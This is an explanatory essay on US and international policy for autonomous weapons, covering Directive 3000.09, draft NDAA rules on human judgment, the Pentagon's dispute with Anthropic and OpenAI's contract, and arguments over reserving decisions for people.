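The department has never formally defined "appropriate". In 2016 the American mission to the United Nations explained that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. Just Security lists other factors, including the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. A captain who switches on a gun facing the open sea may have exercised enough judgment for the whole night, but one such decision would be too little for a munition searching farmland until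 morning. The directive has no test that separates these cases. The officials who review a weapon decide what is appropriate for it, and their successors may decide differently.

The 2023 revision kept the phrase but tightened some of the rules around it and loosened others. For example, the department added a limit on the area of an engagement but dropped the 2012 rule for semi-autonomous weapons that lose their communications link. The department could make these changes without a vote in Congress.

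Congress has since made the department report what it does with the policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, trace three steps, each in an annual defence bill:

- The bill for fiscal 2024 requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and to explain the reasons.
- The bill for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
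- The bill for fiscal 2026 requires written notice within 30 days when the department waives the directive. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a secret annex, and must describe the weapon, the reason and the expected duration of the waiver.

The last of these partly fills a gap in the directive, which sets no expiry date for waivers. These laws give members of Congress information but no power to refuse. A committee could learn of a waiver four weeks after the weapon went into action.

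In a January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. President Trump issued a memorandum on 5 June. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) describes it as directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09.

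That period ended on 3 September. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version, so the January 2023 text is still the public standard. If the department has changed its policy without announcing it, it must brief the committees but doesn't have to tell anyone else.

A short amendment to the definition of "specific target group" could reclassify some weapons. At present, the term means something like a particular formation of tanks. If the department redefined it to include all enemy armour inside a marked area, the tank-hunting munition described in earlier sections would become semi-autonomous without any new software, and might no longer need the senior review. Just Security instead recommends a tighter definition, with clearer limits on how loosely an operator may select a group. It also proposes that the update cover AI agents that plan attacks and recommend them to commanders.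 These agents don't clearly fit the current categories.

A new command may soon influence these choices too. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department is setting deadlines for the command, which Hegseth proposed two months earlier and which is due to begin operating by October 2027. The command could give units consistent training and procedures, which many of them lack. But it would also have an institutional interest in using autonomous weapons widely, so it would be a poor choice as the only body to decide when an approval step can be removed.

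### What Congress might put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June, and the draft would settle more of the division between human and machine decisions. According to the committee's summary, it would write the department's review process into law, with standards for human judgment, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports. The Arms Control Association says the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

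The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements that engineers could build and test. A system must:

- allow human operators to supervise it
- include ways to intervene or terminate its operation
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets
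- comply with the law, treaties, rules of engagement and department policy

These requirements suit a ship's gun better than a one-way munition, because nobody can supervise a munition or take manual control of it once it has lost its link. If the requirements applied throughout a flight, they would rule out most munitions designed to work under jamming, but if they applied only while a link existed, they would add little in the cases that worry people most, where the link is lost. The committee's enthusiasm for autonomous weapons suggests that it intended the looser reading, but officials and perhaps courts would have to decide.

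Keeping records is similarly difficult, because a one-way munition destroys its own memory when it strikes. It would have to transmit the images and match scores before impact, through any jamming that had made autonomy necessary, though a relay drone could help. Even then, the recorded "logic" of a neural network would be only the images it examined and the scores it gave them, which would help investigators but not explain why it gave those scores.

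The incident store could do more than the design rules. It would collect reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Unlike accident inquiries, these reports would begin to show how often operators stop a wrong engagement in time, provided units reported honestly and the department didn't punish them for reporting. The draft also orders a study of how AI affects essential military skills, which matters because operators lose skill when machines do the work.

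The committee gave much of the checking to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who would have to confirm that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it with too few staff to test as thoroughly as the law would require.

Of the draft's rules, the nuclear rule comes closest to reserving a decision entirely for humans. It prohibits using autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed such a ban in 2023, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Agreement is easier on nuclear weapons than on other weapons because the stakes are extreme, the decision is rare, and few officers want to delegate it.

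Even this rule covers only the last step. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that out. Warning systems matter as much as targeting. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Had he reported it as genuine, his leaders would have decided how to respond based on a machine's mistake. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning would be in much the same position, and the proposed rule would allow that.

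Several members of Congress offered alternatives in early June. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), would set requirements for human judgment, and the committee adopted much of it. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The committee's draft mostly follows a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) shows that the draft also covers oversight of the department's rules of engagement, not only weapon design.

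The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a subcommittee's text from May that would instead give the department a year to rewrite the directive itself. The new policy would have to sort systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and the consequences of a mistake. It would cover software that recommends targets or weapons as well as the weapons themselves, which would address a large gap in the 2023 directive. But the department would decide which requirements for operator intervention are "realistic and combat-effective". The text also calls for procedures to field systems rapidly after changes to their software, models or data, so a weapon's behaviour might change faster than its reviewers could follow.

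The Senate bill then stalled. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records a 50–46 vote on 14 July to open debate, ten short of the 60 needed. The House passed its version on 22 July, and negotiators worked from that and from the Senate committee's draft. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text with a brief announcement that gives no details of the autonomy provisions. Neither chamber's rules bind the Pentagon until Congress passes the final bill and the president signs it.

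### Whether a supplier may limit military use

Companies that sell AI to armed forces can also try to reserve decisions for people through contract terms. In 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In his January strategy, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts within 180 days. The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over these terms in February.

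In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions. He supported partially autonomous weapons and conceded that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he wrote that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said the company had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

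Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said the department wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions.

By their own accounts, neither side wanted to put Claude in charge of such a weapon at the time, but they disagreed about who could rule it out. The department has a good argument from democracy, since voters can remove a president but not a supplier's board. It also has a practical one, since a commander using models from four companies, each with its own list of forbidden uses, might have to work out in the middle of an operation which model could do what. "Fully autonomous" is already hard to define in a government directive, and separate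 company definitions would add to the difficulty.

A supplier, however, knows things about its product that the buyer doesn't. An engine maker can refuse to certify an engine above a certain temperature without anyone seeing that as interference in military decisions. Anthropic's reliability argument is similar, but its restriction covered a whole type of use rather than a condition in which the model fails. The two sides could have narrowed their disagreement by agreeing on tests that a model would have to pass before anyone used it in a weapon, though they would still have had to settle who judged the results. A company is also normally free to refuse a sale, even for reasons its customer finds foolish.

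On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the measures before her, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered that case. Together, the rulings kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it continue working with other agencies. Both were interim rulings on the government's actions against Anthropic, and neither settled how far a supplier may restrict military use.

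OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It accepted "all lawful purposes", but barred the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract fixed those standards as they stood, citing the 2023 directive, so that a later change of policy would not loosen them. This became important in June, when the president ordered the rewrite, because a contract tied to whatever policy was current would have let the Pentagon change OpenAI's limit alone. Even the fixed standards may allow considerable autonomy, because the 2023 directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

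Basumallik and colleagues report that the president's June memorandum also gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to review and update their procurement processes, so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Having more suppliers reduces what any one company can prevent by refusing to sell. A refusal can still delay a use and make it public, which may be valuable, but once another company agrees to sell, only a rule that binds the customer can keep a decision with people.

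### Other governments and the UN talks

Britain's standard resembles the American one. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy paper, required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean real-time supervision or control through limits set beforehand. A munition without a data link might therefore satisfy British policy if its commander had chosen the area, time and targets well. "Involvement" is weaker than "control", but the British standard covers a weapon's whole life, while the American one concentrates on judgment over the use of force.

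The ICRC rejects this flexibility and wants binding rules with fixed prohibitions. In October 2023 its president and the UN Secretary-General jointly called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026.

China has supported a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapon. Its submissions to the UN talks in 2018 and 2022 describe unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout the whole process, impossible to terminate once started, indiscriminate in killing, and able to evolve through learning beyond what people expect. China appears to require all five features. An army would have little use for such a weapon, and a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch. In 2018 China also distinguished between using such weapons, which it was willing to ban, and developing them.

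Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide what form human control takes. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

The table applies these positions to three weapons. It assumes that each would otherwise comply with the law of armed conflict.

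| Position | Supervised ship's gun, firing at missiles | Tank-hunting munition over farmland, no data link | Drone that chooses which soldiers to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 directive | Allowed, normally without senior review | Allowed if senior officials approve | Allowed if senior officials approve |
| Britain | Allowed if human involvement suits the context | Same test; good limits before launch might pass it | Same test, and harder to pass |
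| China's definition | Allowed | Allowed unless it has all five features | Allowed unless it has all five features |
| Russia | Left to the state | Left to the state | Left to the state |
| ICRC proposals | Allowed if no civilians are nearby | Banned, because civilians use the farmland | Banned |

Everybody would allow the gun, at least on an empty sea. The disagreement concerns weapons that hunt, and above all those that hunt people.

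On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, states meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to produce a text and that states did not decide whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process toward a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

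The talks take place under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text. Negotiators will therefore probably settle on wording that each government can interpret for itself. A draft from earlier rounds included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which takes "context-appropriate" from the British, "judgement" from the Americans and "control" from campaigners. A binding text that contains only that phrase may change less than a non-binding one that lists prohibited targets. States that want more could negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Those treaties were stricter, but the United States, Russia and China did not join them.

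### A fixed list or a flexible standard

A fixed list would name the decisions that only a person may make, such as launching a nuclear weapon, adding a class of target or loosening the rules of engagement. Its main advantage is that an engineer can design to it, a lieutenant can remember it, and an investigator can establish whether somebody broke it. A breach is much harder to establish under a requirement for "appropriate" judgment, because a commander can nearly always call what happened appropriate in the circumstances.

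Critics reply that a list only moves the argument into its definitions. The rule "Only a person may select a target" becomes unclear when a tank formation scatters and a swarm searches for the individual tanks. A force can also follow a list without preserving any human judgment. In 2003, an officer took a step that required a human by ordering Patriot launchers to ready, and the order still started a launch that nobody understood. Lists also become outdated, as Fitts's did when computers surpassed people at tasks he had assigned to people. This last objection is weaker against decisions reserved for people, because somebody has to answer for those decisions however good the software becomes.

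A better reason for a list is that it resists pressure. If an official gets 20 urgent requests a year to relax an approval step and has a 90% chance of refusing each one, the chance of refusing all 20 is only 12%. The real chance is probably lower, because each exception sets a precedent for the next request. If a law reserves the decision, the official cannot legally grant the request, and the commander has less reason to ask. Governments under enough pressure do break or repeal their laws, but repeal takes a public vote, while a waiver takes one signature and a letter within 30 days.

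A list of rules can set different conditions for different weapons. The American directive does this when it exempts supervised guns that defend ships against objects but denies the exemption to weapons that select people. Supporters of a flexible standard argue that one rule can't sensibly cover a gun at sea, a radar-hunting drone in a desert and a swarm above a town, because a ban strict enough to protect the town would also disarm the ship. This is a sound objection to a single rule for all weapons, but not to a list with conditions.

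The strongest argument for flexibility is the need for speed in defence, because a crew that stops to confirm each incoming missile may die. No reasonable list of decisions reserved for humans would include that confirmation. But few of the other decisions are so urgent. Headquarters takes hours or days to approve new rules of engagement, and reviewing a new target class takes far longer. Having software make those decisions in milliseconds wouldn't make them much safer. Missile defence is therefore a weak reason for a government to keep flexibility over everything else.

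The last argument is that a force that waits for approval before attacking may lose to an enemy whose weapons don't wait, and that enemy may not have signed any agreement. Just Security's account of the V2U, a Russian munition that reportedly selects its own targets, shows that this concern is reasonable. However, how much it matters depends on the decision being automated. An enemy's faster drones are a reason to automate interception and perhaps some attacks on tanks, but not to let software declare that a war has begun, because an opponent gains nothing from the hour a government spends checking. Everyone else is still bound by the law even if an enemy is willing to kill civilians.

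The adversary argument is also hard for outsiders to test, because armed forces keep their best evidence secret and each side can cite the other's programme to justify its own. Legislators could ask for the evidence case by case. A department that wants to drop an approval step should be able to show the committees, in closed session if necessary, how many missions failed because an operator was too slow and how many wrong strikes the same operators prevented. The incident store in the Senate committee's draft would supply the number of prevented strikes. Without that number, the case for removing the operator rests on the failed missions, because those are the ones commanders remember.
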